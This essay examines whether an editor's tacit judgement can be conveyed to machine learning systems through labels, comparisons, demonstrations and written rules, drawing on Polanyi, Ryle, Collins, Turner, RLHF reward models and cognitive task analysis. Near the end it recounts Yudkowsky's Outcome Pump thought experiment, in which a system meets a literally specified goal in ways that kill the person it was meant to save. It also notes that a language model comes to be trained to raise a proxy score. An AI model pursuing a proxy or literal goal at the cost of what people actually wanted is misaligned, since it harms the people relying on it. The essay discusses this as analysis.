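# Conveying tacit human judgement to machine learning systems through labels, feedback and specified goals

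## Tacit judgement, and what it would mean to convey it

Tacit judgement is the ability to judge cases reliably without being able to state criteria that would reproduce the verdicts. For example, a magazine editor might receive about a thousand short stories a year and print thirty. She decides quickly and seldom changes her mind on a second reading, and colleagues who know the magazine can usually see the point of her choices afterwards. But when asked for her rule, she says that a story should grip her, and an assistant who searches the next pile for gripping stories picks the wrong ones.

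Builders of machine learning systems often want a program to pick out good stories, helpful answers or abnormal scans, but the people who can do this cannot write down how they do it. These people can provide past decisions, partial advice and perhaps a worked example. It is unclear how much of their judgement this material conveys.

The editor is invented, but real editors describe themselves similarly. In *To Reach the Literary Editor*, a 2012 essay about his magazine *Fiction*, Mirsky reports that he has no formula in his head and usually knows by the bottom of the first page whether he wants to read on. He can state some of what he wants. A lapse into cliché, for example, ruins a story for him, however interesting the plot. But he admits that he "can't entirely explain" why one writer delights him while another leaves him cold. His screening readers, who face more than a thousand submissions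 a year, sometimes understand what he is looking for and sometimes don't. So a judgement is rarely entirely tacit. Mirsky could explain his rule about clichés to anyone, and only the part of his judgement that he can't put into words is tacit.

### Unstated, secret or merely a whim

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave the idea its usual wording, that there are things we know but cannot tell. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work on the subject, asks whether "cannot" means "not at this moment" or "not ever". A judgement only has to meet the first, weaker condition to be tacit. If somebody works out the editor's rule ten years from now, her judgement will still have been tacit until then.

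Some of what an editor knows is just unsaid. Suppose she never takes Christmas stories because the magazine does not come out in winter. The assistant keeps sending them to her, and she would have told him to stop if it had crossed her mind that he didn't know. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) calls this "mismatched salience": one person does not realise that the other needs telling, and the other does not know the right question to ask. Collins counts this as tacit knowledge, since his definition covers whatever people can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or did not, set out in words or formulae. Tacit judgement is narrower and excludes rules that are only unstated, such as one a good interviewer could get out of the editor in an afternoon.

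She may also have reasons that she keeps to herself. For example, she may know that she will not print a story mocking the magazine's main donor. Collins calls this concealed knowledge, a category that also includes details a journal had no room for. He finds such cases of little philosophical interest, because only logistics or a wish to hide the knowledge prevents people from sharing it. His later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, classes secrets as "relational" tacit knowledge, which Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, explains is tacit only in relation to specific circumstances and relationships. The donor rule and the editor's feel for a good ending both lead to rejections in her files, so neither a person nor a learning system can tell from the files alone which of them lay behind a given rejection.

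Whim is harder to separate from tacit judgement. If the editor's preferences are only whims, a machine can be right only about her next mood. David Hume's essay on taste, which appears in *Readings in the History of Æsthetics*, retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste wine from a large barrel. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, an old key with a leather thong turns up at the bottom. The kinsmen could not have proved their verdicts at the time, but both were responding to something in the barrel.

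Short stories have no key at the bottom. Hume wanted a rule that would reconcile people's differing sentiments, or failing that at least a decision between them, and researchers who study taste today have to pick some substitute for the key:

- Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, look to shared agreement. Tacit knowledge, for them, is what people collectively agree on but struggle to articulate, and they put personal preference in a separate term of their model, together with noise.
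- *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) takes the majority vote of expert raters as the right answer, so that a model cannot succeed just by predicting what draws clicks. Its raters judge fit to a stated period and circle, since a good poster in the style of 2000 may be a poor screen for a minimal app of the 2020s.
- *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) does without expert judges. It shows a model a fork in a long task, hides everything that came afterwards, and counts how often the model picks the direction that led to better later work.

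The editor can be right or wrong about which stories belong in her magazine, even though another magazine would print quite different ones. The provision about period and circle allows for this. A program that did well on the outcome test could still disagree with her about most stories, so a good result would show that it had good judgement without showing that it had learned hers.

All these substitutes leave room for a judge to be mistaken, which a whim does not. Polanyi made a similar point about scientists close to a discovery. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes him as writing that their knowledge is personal, but that there is "no trace in it of self-indulgence". Actual verdicts are messier. Mirsky recalls an unsolicited story from a writer who mentioned that her husband had been at college with him. He replied that he didn't remember the husband but liked the story, and he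 now concedes that the personal touch may have made it stand out from the other submissions.

### Ways of handing it over

Suppose the magazine wants a program to screen submissions. The publisher could begin by choosing an objective, the quantity a system is built or trained to increase, such as copies sold. Nobody at the magazine equates sales with good stories, so sales would be a proxy, a measurable stand-in that leaves out some of what people want.

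Or the editor could write criteria, meaning rules, rubrics or instructions that state what counts as good. Magazines already do this for human writers, though without much confidence. *What We Want*, the guidelines of the speculative fiction magazine Shimmer, told writers that the best way to understand the magazine's taste was to read an issue, but also gave some criteria, such as a leaning towards contemporary fantasy over sword and sorcery. The fiction editor of the Southern Indiana Review concedes that it is easy to point writers to recent issues instead of offering an aesthetic statement, then offers one that asks for "stories of consequence". That is no doubt an honest account of the editor's taste, but it would give very little help to someone sorting submissions.

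The advice to read an issue amounts to handing over labels. A label is one recorded human verdict on one case, here "accept" or "reject". A year of the magazine provides thirty labels, all "accept". The magazine doesn't publish the 970 rejected stories, so a program with access to the editor's files would have much more information than a subscriber who read every issue.

A comparison is a record of which of two outputs a person judged better. Making one is easier for the judge than writing criteria or writing a story. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a core reason the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The drawback is that a comparison records only which output was better, not how good either one was. If the editor picks the less dreary of two dreary stories, the record looks the same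 as it would for a choice between two excellent stories.

Finally, the judge can demonstrate the task while the learner studies how it is done. The editor might rewrite a weak ending and give the program both versions. Pinhanez (2019), in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, counts demonstrations as teaching, along with concepts, definitions and procedures. He uses "training" only for showing a machine which outputs belong to which inputs, and he thinks experts are better at teaching than training and happier doing it.

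Labels, comparisons and demonstrations all point at instances. Polanyi observed that pointing always leaves a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by an intelligent effort of his own. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. A machine has to bridge the gap through its training.

### What the machine does with it

In machine learning, training means adjusting the numbers inside a model, a little at a time, so that its outputs come closer to a recorded target. Suppose the editor has kept ten years of files, containing ten thousand stories and her decision on each. For each story, the model predicts her decision. The training procedure compares the prediction with her actual decision, shifts the numbers in the direction that would have made the prediction better, and moves on to the next story.

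To find out whether the program has done more than memorise, its builders keep some stories out of training, then count how often it matches the editor's verdict on these held-out cases. She rejects 97 stories in every hundred, so a program that rejected everything would match her verdict 97 per cent of the time. A sensible test therefore uses equal numbers of acceptances and rejections.

A language model, the type of program behind chatbots, usually learns a great deal in pretraining. This is its first training, in which it learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Lambert credits this stage with the model's knowledge of the world, its fluency and its broad capabilities. Pretraining does not make the model an assistant. When Lambert gives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model, it completes the sentence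 with George W. Bush, carries on to the governor of Florida, and ends up in scraps of web text about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B answers in two sentences and stops, having also been through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of material chosen for a purpose.

Comparisons often enter by way of a reward model, a model trained on human labels or comparisons to score outputs, whose scores then train another model. A common recipe is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a predicted choice. If story A has score a and story B has score b, then

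probability that the judge prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give each story a 50 per cent chance of being the one the editor prefers, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring story a chance of about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. The reward model then scores the language model's stories in the editor's place, and further training pushes the language model towards stories that score higher. Lambert explains that this is appealing because many objectives are easy for people to judge but hard to write as an exact function. But the language model is now trained to raise the score, which is a proxy for the editor's opinion of stories, most of which she will never read.

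### Three standards for "conveyed"

If the screening program does well on its held-out stories, whether the editor has conveyed her judgement to it depends on what counts as conveying.

The least demanding standard is agreement on similar cases, meaning that the learner gives the judge's verdicts on new cases of the kind she labelled. Held-out stories test this because they come from the same pile as the training stories. A program can pass the test with a very crude rule. Suppose the test set contains 100 acceptances and 100 rejections, and 88 of the accepted stories run over 4,000 words but only 14 of the rejected ones do, because the writers who take the most trouble over this magazine also happen to write longer stories. A program that accepts every story over 4,000 words will match the editor on 88 acceptances and 86 rejections, which is 87 per cent. The program can learn this rule without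 being given it, because any finite set of labels fits many different rules and this one is easy to find.

In spring the editor plans an issue of stories under 1,000 words. The program rejects every submission, though she would have accepted a dozen. It has failed at agreement on unfamiliar cases, which requires giving the verdicts the judge would reach, on reflection, about kinds of case she did not label. Reflection matters here because the editor has never judged stories this short. She might take back her first reactions, and she may have no settled view of some stories until she has read many. This standard is therefore more demanding than agreement on similar cases, and also less definite, because the right answer may not exist yet when the program has to give one.

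The most demanding standard, same grounds, requires the learner to reach its verdicts because of the considerations that move the judge. Mirsky's managing editors usually know what excites him, but knowing that is different from being excited by it. Similarly, a better screening program might respond to whatever resembles the work of past prize-winners. If prize juries happen to share the editor's taste, the program will agree with her about the very short stories too, and about everything else anyone thinks to try. But this agreement depends on a coincidence, and when the juries' taste changes, the program's verdicts will stop matching hers.

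*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises a similar worry about people. Collins had studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser, which worked only if a certain lead was short. People who copied a working design got a short lead and a working laser without knowing that the length mattered. Collins called this tacit knowledge. The paper casts doubt on whether it was knowledge, since nobody was responding to the length of the lead and the success came from the copying. A program that reproduces an editor's verdicts may likewise succeed by copying, without having the editor's knowledge.

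A program that shared the editor's grounds might still disagree with her sometimes, just as two editors can care about the same things in a story and disagree about a particular one. Her grounds can be compared with the program's to some extent even if she cannot put them into words. Someone can pad a story without changing anything else, or change only its ending, and see whether her verdict and the program's change in the same way.

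Much of the dispute over whether machines acquire such judgement or only approximate it arises because people apply different standards. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) bases the claim in its title on the finding that a model's learned verdicts carry over to papers from later years and to fields outside its training. This is evidence of agreement, including in some unfamiliar cases, but it leaves open which features of a paper affect the model's verdicts. Pinhanez thinks labels are a poor way to transfer expertise. He compares the process to grinding beef so that it will pass through a narrow tube and expecting a steak at the far end, though he grants that for some problems the knowledge survives. He also wrongly predicted a deep learning winter, but that error doesn't refute his view of labels, because a system can be extremely useful without having acquired an expert's judgement.

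A publisher who wants the pile sorted and a critic who wants the editor's sense of a story preserved could both accept the program's 87 per cent score and still disagree about whether the editor had conveyed her judgement. If they disagreed instead about how the program would do on the very short stories, the editor could settle that by reading them.

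## Why skilled judgement resists being put into words

Asking the editor to write down how she decides tends to fail, though it would save the publisher a great deal of trouble if it worked. Philosophers and sociologists have offered several explanations, which don't all concern the same failure. Some argue that no list of rules will make its reader skilful, and others that no list matches what the skilled person does. A list could be accurate and still fail to pass on the skill, just as a cookery book might describe a perfect omelette and be useless to someone who can't cook.

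### A rule for applying the rule

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns them by heart but still plays badly. The right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, and when it does, he may not see how it applies to the position.

Ryle uses the case against what he calls the intellectualist view, on which people act intelligently because they first consider some rule or truth and then act on it. He thinks this leads to an endless regress:

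1. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the person guides it by considering a rule.
2. Considering a rule is also something people do, and they can do it well or badly. Someone may pick the wrong rule, for example, or misread the right one.
3. Considering a rule stupidly would not make the act intelligent, so the person has to consider it intelligently.
4. By the supposition in step 1, that requires considering a further rule, and doing so intelligently requires another, without end.
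5. Nobody can get through an endless series of rules before acting, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.
6. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle compares this to a world where nobody could get a loan because nobody had any money. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) restates the argument with an instruction manual. Following the manual takes skills, such as knowing how to use a screwdriver. If every skill needed its own instructions, the reader would need instructions for following instructions.

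The editor has the same difficulty when she writes "reject stories that lapse into cliché", because her assistant has to judge what counts as a cliché. She can give him a list of tired phrases, but he still has to judge whether a slight variation on one is also tired, or whether a character is using one as a joke. At some point he has to recognise a cliché without another rule to guide him.

Her judgement may still fit a rule. Ryle says it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he gives Mrs Beeton's recipes as an example of principles extracted from the practice of good cooks. He calls such rules "banisters for toddlers", useful to people who are still learning. He also points out that giving advice takes skills of its own, including the ability to abstract and to express oneself. So an editor who can't state her rule may just lack those skills.

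Ryle recommends teaching through exercises, with criticism, examples and some precepts. He distinguishes training from drill, which is how a circus seal learns its tricks. A recruit learns to march by drill, but he learns to read maps by training, which also teaches him what a mistake is and how to correct one. If Ryle is right, corrected examples should succeed where maxims alone fail. One test of whether the assistant has been trained or only drilled is whether he can find his own bad decisions before the editor does.

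Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, defend a form of intellectualism, arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. On their analysis, quoted in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows to be a way for her to ride, and she knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". People can think of the same fact in different ways. A man who sees his own reflection may think "that man's coat is on fire" and do nothing until he realises that he is that man. Similarly, Hannah and someone who has only read about cycling might both know that a certain way of riding works, but only Hannah thinks of it as a rider does.

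Stanley and Williamson answer Ryle's regress argument by saying that people can use a fact without considering it. Someone leaving a room uses his knowledge that turning the knob and pushing opens the door, even though he doesn't think about it. If using knowledge takes no separate act of considering it, the regress never starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends Ryle by arguing that he used "knowledge-that" to mean the consideration of maxims and instructions. On that reading, Stanley and Williamson escape his argument by giving up the view he attacked.

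Intellectualists still have to explain why Hannah can ride and the reader can't. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical Modes of Presentation* that a person could know that a certain way is a way to swim without knowing how to swim, and that practical modes of presentation do not solve this problem. He points out that intellectualists can't explain what knowing how to swim is by saying that the swimmer knows that *this* is a way to swim, if only people who can swim are able to think of it as "this way".

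The dispute makes little difference to the assistant. Ryle would have him practise to acquire an ability, while Stanley and Williamson would presumably have him practise to grasp a fact in the right way. On their view, it could be the same fact that the editor knows.

### Attending from and attending to

Polanyi's account begins with people who recognise something without applying any rule they could name. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his remark that we can pick out a face we know among a million and usually can't say how. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1967) he considers an objection from police work. A witness who can't describe a suspect can often build a likeness by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Polanyi grants that this method conveys much of the witness's knowledge. But the witness still has to match the pictures to the face she remembers, and she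 can't say how she does that.

Polanyi's explanation is that we attend *from* some things *to* others. A blind man with a stick attends from the pressure in his palm to the kerb at the far end. If he turns his attention to his palm, he loses track of the kerb. In the same way, we attend from the features of a face to the face, relying on the features without looking at them. Polanyi also cites an experiment in which psychologists showed people many nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but because they were attending from the syllables to the shock, they couldn't identify the syllables when asked.

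On this account, the editor relies on a story's sentences, pauses and omissions while focusing on whether it grips her. When the publisher asks for her criteria, she has to focus on those details themselves, and they no longer affect her as they did while she was reading. Her answer may be sincere and still leave out most of what moved her.

*Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes how a pupil can still learn such judgement. A medical student attends a course on diagnosing lung diseases from X-ray images. The radiologist comments on shadows, but the student sees only a heart and ribs with a few spidery blotches between them, and suspects that the experts are making it up. After some weeks of listening and looking at new cases, he begins to forget the ribs and see the lungs. The radiologist can point to a shadow, but Polanyi thought pointing always leaves a gap, which the student has to bridge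 by discovering for himself which details to rely on to recognise the shadow.

If this is right, a student needs many cases with an expert's comments on them, and may make no visible progress for a while. It is less clear how he finds the right particulars. He could rely on features of the image that the radiologist ignores and still reach her diagnoses. The nonsense-syllable experiment doesn't help here, because the psychologists chose the connection themselves and so knew the right clue, whereas nobody has a list of the clues the radiologist uses.

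### When the expert stops using rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, trace how a learner gets from rules to judgement. Their *Mind over Machine* (1986) describes five stages, with learning to drive as one of the examples:

- The novice follows rules about features that anyone can recognise without experience, such as changing gear at a certain speed on the speedometer.
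- The advanced beginner also uses things he has learned from cases, such as the sound of a straining engine, which his instructor could point out but not define.
- The competent driver notices more than he can handle, so he chooses a goal and attends to what bears on it. He now feels responsible for how things turn out.
- The proficient driver sees at once that he is going too fast for a wet bend, and then decides whether to brake or ease off the accelerator.
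- The expert slows down appropriately, usually without deciding anything.

So the editor may once have had rules, which she can recite when the publisher asks for them. The brothers thought this happened when engineers interviewed experts to build "expert systems", programs that run on written rules. The expert supplied beginners' rules, so the program performed like a competent beginner. The brothers were more hopeful about neural networks, which learn from examples, but they doubted that a network would generalise as people do.

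In one demonstration, Julio Kaplan, an International Master at chess, played at about five seconds a move while adding numbers read out to him at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The result suggests that good chess moves don't depend on conscious calculation, at least at that speed and for that player. Kaplan's brain could still have been using rules without his being aware of it. Ryle had already dismissed "implicit" knowledge of rules as an evasion, because a person could have such knowledge and still play like a fool. His objection counts against treating the rules as the whole skill, but they might still be part of it.

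On the Dreyfuses' account, written rules are useful early in teaching but work poorly in its later stages. The learner needs to work through many varied cases and care about the results. An assistant who sorts old files with nothing at stake should therefore stop improving at around competence. The magazine could check this prediction.

### Why a virtuous person has no code

The Dreyfus brothers describe experts who no longer rely on the rules they once followed. In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) argues that moral judgement never had a complete set of rules behind it. He treats a kind person's reliable sensitivity to what kindness requires in a situation as a form of knowledge that nobody could write out as a code. However carefully someone drew up such a code, they would meet cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong to them. For example, the rule "comfort people who are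 upset" fails when a man is upset because everyone keeps comforting him.

McDowell argues that a kind person's verdicts can be rational even if no principle guides them. Many philosophers would object that only a principle could guarantee that her verdicts are more than a series of reactions. McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a teacher trains a pupil to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding two. After reaching 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. The examples he has seen don't exclude this, and he could also misunderstand any further instruction. People agree about the series because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. McDowell concludes that a formula doesn't provide the guarantee these philosophers want even in arithmetic, so it is unreasonable to demand one for kindness.

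This removes an objection to his view without showing that the view is true. McDowell thinks it will be obvious to anyone without the prejudice that moral outlooks have no code, but it will not be obvious to a utilitarian who accepts a single principle. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) raise another difficulty in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. Children learn moral words from a limited number of examples and go on to apply them to new ones, and it is hard to see how they could do this unless the examples have something in common. McDowell can reply that kind acts do have something in common, but that only a person who shares the kind person's concerns would see it as a similarity. For example, telling a friend the truth about his novel and keeping quiet about it at his mother's funeral may both be kind, though they have little in common on the surface.

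If McDowell is right, a pupil who doesn't care about what a kind person cares about could study any number of verdicts about kindness without learning to judge new cases. His argument doesn't settle whether such a pupil could learn the pattern some other way.

### "Like this"

Gascoigne and Thornton (2013) argue in *Tacit Knowledge* that all knowledge can be expressed, but not all of it in general terms that would serve in any context. They think people who call skilled knowledge inexpressible set too strict a standard for expressing it. A carpenter who can't describe how to plane a difficult board can still express what he knows by planing one and saying "you do it like this". His knowledge is tacit because he needs the board, the plane and a pupil who is watching to express it.

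Philosophers disagree about whether a demonstration has to leave something out. Polanyi thinks it does, but Thornton's *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* cites an exchange in which Wittgenstein imagines someone complaining that a teacher gives examples and leaves the pupil to guess "the essential thing". Wittgenstein replies that any explanation he can give himself he gives to the pupil too. The pupil may misunderstand, but the teacher isn't holding back a fuller explanation. Collins draws a different lesson from the example of continuing a number series. Even "add two" could lead someone to write 82, 822, 8222, and he concludes that since explanations never go far enough, something unspoken must fill the gap.

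Pointing works better for teaching planing than for teaching editing. When the carpenter says "like this", the pupil can see which movement he means. If the editor holds up a story and says "good stories are like this", she might mean the ending, the tone or the lack of dialogue. She can make her meaning clearer by putting two versions of an ending side by side and saying "this one". If Gascoigne and Thornton are right, such a demonstration can convey all that she knows to someone in a position to follow it. A file of her old decisions might not, because it contains the stories and her verdicts but none of the occasions when she could have pointed to what she meant.

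Saying "like this" also works only if the listener can already see much of what is being shown. The carpenter's remark will mean little to someone who has never held a plane. So even if tacit knowledge can be expressed, it could still be very hard to teach.

### Collins's three kinds

Whether teaching works may depend on why the knowledge is tacit. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by the obstacle to making it explicit, and says that the three usually occur together in practice.

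Relational tacit knowledge, such as the editor's rules about Christmas stories and the magazine's donor, is tacit for no deep reason. People can make any item of it explicit, though probably not all of it at once. Much of what passed between the laser builders in Collins's early research was relational. He visited six of the seven British laboratories involved, and *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his finding that nobody built a working laser using written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who knew how. To transfer relational knowledge, people have to talk to each other more and ask better questions.

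Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance, or r ∼ v²/α. No rider can use this formula, because the bicycle would fall over before they finished the calculation. Collins suggests that a robot with quicker reactions might be able to use it. He has also discussed cycling on the Moon, where weaker gravity would give the rider more time. So a scientific description can make somatic knowledge explicit, and a fast enough machine could act on it, but a human learner on Earth has to practise.

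Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Collins gives the example of the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street". What counts as too close depends on the circumstances, and a rule for recognising the circumstances would need further rules. In another of his examples, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable depends on what people in that society expect of bread. A newcomer can learn such things by joining in, but a machine could do so only if somebody first solved what Collins calls the "socialization problem". He says that, "as far as we can foresee", small steps from present knowledge won't solve it, though he allows that some genius may prove him wrong.

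The editor's rule about clichés depends on collective knowledge. A phrase becomes a cliché because of what other people have written, so a fresh image can become stale within a few years. She can state the rule in a sentence, but to apply it her assistant has to keep reading what other people publish.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins classifies tasks and leaves out the knowledge people have of them. On his account, bicycle riding becomes less tacit if an engineer builds a cycling robot. Yet the robot doesn't change what a child who can already ride knows, or how much of it she can put into words. The objection seems right about the child, and a machine that balances a bicycle by formula hasn't received her knowledge of how to ride. Collins's approach is still useful to someone who only wants the task done, because it distinguishes obstacles caused by human limits from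 those any learner would face.

### Turner's objection

All these accounts assume that a successful pupil acquires something the teacher already has. The philosopher Stephen Turner doubts this. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he asks whether practices are "shared" in more than a figurative sense, and he restates his answer in *Tacitness in Practice Theory* (2013).

People usually observe that members of a group understand each other, he says, assume that this would be impossible without a common framework, and conclude that the members have one. But arguments like Polanyi's show at most that each person needs something tacit in addition to explicit rules, not that everyone needs the same thing. For several people to acquire the same tacit thing, someone would have to pass it on, and a pupil has only what he can see and hear. He watches the teacher, tries for himself and gets corrected.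 The correction applies to his performance and stops once that is good enough, whatever is going on inside him. So training can make performances alike but can't ensure that the same habit lies behind them.

Suppose the editor trains two assistants. One learns to notice when a narrator explains too much, and the other learns to notice when the sentences lose their rhythm. Most weak stories have both faults, so after a year of correction each assistant agrees with the editor 95% of the time. On Turner's account, this is how successful teaching works, with each assistant building a private habit rather than receiving the editor's.

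Turner considers whether the habit itself could pass from one person to another through mirror neurons, which fire both when we make a movement and when we see someone else make it. He argues that the brain can copy only what is visible, and that what it copies depends on who is watching. He thinks mirror neurons may explain why French women began to walk differently, without any training, after American films reached Paris, a change noticed by the anthropologist Marcel Mauss. But dancers mirror something different from non-dancers when they see the same movements, and none of the millions of people who have watched Tiger Woods's golf swing has copied it exactly.

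If he is right, people also only approximate one another's judgement. A learning system that matched the editor's verdicts through some habit of its own would not have done worse than her assistants for that reason alone, though its approximation could still be much cruder than theirs.

Turner sets a very high standard for sharing, though, because he says real sharing would have to be free of error. By that standard people hardly share explicit beliefs either, since he calls explicit communication notoriously error-prone. Yet two passengers who have read the same timetable both know that the train leaves at nine, however different their brains are. Stanley and Williamson could say something similar about two cyclists who know the same fact about how to ride, though each learned it from different falls. Turner might answer that we can find out what the passengers believe by asking them, but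 can't find out about a habit that way. That is a reason to doubt that the cyclists' habits match, but not evidence that they differ.

Feedback can also cover more than the final verdict. The editor can ask an assistant what bothered him about a story, or change the rhythm of a paragraph to test his reasons. Each test rules out some of the habits he might have. No number of tests will rule out all but one, so Turner's point still holds, but the remaining differences between the assistants' habits may be small. Those differences should show when the assistants judge something new. They may well disagree about a story written as a set of recipes, with no narrator to explain too much. If they kept agreeing with each other and with the editor about every odd submission, it would be harder to believe that their habits had little in common. Turner could still attribute the agreement to similar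 brains and similar reading, without anything having passed from the editor to them.

Turner reports that other critics, Theodore Schatzki and Joseph Rouse, deny that a practice is a cause inside people's heads. For Rouse, a practice divides actions into correct and incorrect. Schatzki says that a practice "orchestrates" what people do, which doesn't require them all to have the same thing in mind. On this view, an assistant goes wrong when his choice doesn't fit the way the magazine works, whether or not his habits resemble the editor's. This explains well what a mistake is, but it leaves open how an assistant comes to judge correctly, which was Turner's question. Turner notes that Schatzki himself thinks the accounts differ only over what needs explaining.

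*Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice* (1998), which takes the side of Polanyi's followers, criticises Turner for relying entirely on individual habits for his explanation, and calls the result needlessly atomistic. Collins moves further from Turner's individualism. Taber's *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (2013) reports that Collins places collective tacit knowledge in society itself, whose members' brains connect rather as neurones do within a single brain, and regards the individual as a kind of parasite on it. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), Turner replies that an account of how people come to understand each other socially can explain the same things without a collective object.

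Collins and Turner can both cite the same evidence. Polanyi observed that scientific traditions are hard to transplant, and that equipment and a little training are not enough to start one. Laboratories therefore hire junior scientists who have worked with a technique elsewhere. Collins can say that these scientists bring what they absorbed from their old community, while Turner can say that they bring habits shaped by correction in their old laboratory. Both could also explain it if one of the editor's assistants left for five years and came back with an outdated sense of what counts as a cliché. Collins would say that he had lost touch with the society where the knowledge is, and Turner would say that nobody had been correcting him.

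## Goals written as objectives, rules and rubrics

Collins and Turner disagree about what an assistant picks up from the editor, but both expect him to spend time with her. A publisher who wants a program instead of an assistant may hope to skip that step by having the editor write down what she is looking for. Engineers tried this with experts in many fields in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built the expert systems that the Dreyfus brothers criticised. MYCIN, a Stanford program for identifying blood infections and suggesting antibiotics, used several hundred rules of the form "if these findings are present, conclude this, with this much confidence".

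To get such rules, an engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote down the answers as rules, ran the program on some cases and showed the specialist the results. When the specialist objected to a conclusion, the engineer added a condition or an exception. This process was so slow that builders called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. If the editor refined her rule about clichés this way, each exception would need further rules for recognising when it applied.

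### What experts leave out

Later researchers measured how much experts miss when they explain their own work. They used cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* describes the aim of these methods as capturing the decisions that an observer can't see and the knowledge behind them.

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons, all with a reputation as outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy to junior residents. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer later went through the films with the surgeons and asked about their decisions. The researchers used these interviews to compile a list of 26 steps and a list of decision points, then compared the original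 teaching with both. The surgeons had mentioned 46 to 61 per cent of the steps, but had explained how to carry out only 26 to 50 per cent. They had described 43, 38 and 25 per cent of the decision points.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar exercise with a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. While teaching it, three experts left out an average of 73 per cent of the decision steps. When interviewers asked them to describe the operation, they covered 44 per cent of a 46-item reference list unprompted and 66 per cent with prompting.

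Sullivan and colleagues studied only three surgeons and, with no accepted list of steps to compare with, relied on experts at their own hospital. But the finding isn't limited to surgery. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) note in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* that experts in various fields often omit critical information about their judgements and decisions.

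These percentages don't measure the share of a surgeon's skill that is tacit. The researchers could count a decision as missing only if some surgeon eventually described it in an interview, so the list leaves out anything that no surgeon could describe. Some of the items also name a judgement without explaining how to make it. For example, one decision point in the colonoscopy list is "Determine how much you can push without causing harm", and a resident who reads it still has to learn how much that is.

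Sullivan and colleagues think experts omit steps because practice has made them automatic and no longer conscious, but that good questions can recover them. The Dreyfus brothers would say that the expert has stopped using steps and that the interviewer gets a reconstruction. The studies don't show which view is right, because nobody checked whether surgeons were following the recovered steps when they operated. Sullivan and colleagues cite two randomised studies in which surgical trainees learned better from a curriculum based on such interviews. That is a good reason to do the interviews, but it fits both views, since the Dreyfuses also thought that written rules help beginners.

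Militello helped develop a simplified version of the method for practitioners who have never studied cognitive psychology. A publisher could therefore try it on the editor, and would probably get a much longer list of criteria than the editor first gave.

### Wishes and their listeners

Omissions do little harm when the listener can fill them in. A surgeon who teaches a resident to remove a polyp doesn't add that the patient should survive. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device that can't fill in anything. His "Outcome Pump" keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man uses it to try to save his mother from a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so he sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If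 he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

The man wanted his mother to live, and he specified distance because it usually goes with being rescued. He didn't mention explosions because he would never consider a plan that involved one. A human rescuer wouldn't either, so the request sounds safe. With the Outcome Pump he would have to exclude each disaster separately, and he can't list them all because he can't foresee which of his values an unusual route to the goal will affect. He would want her to escape without burns or terror, and he would reluctantly accept the death of the family dog, but not of another person. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The exact wording hardly matters if the listener shares the speaker's values.

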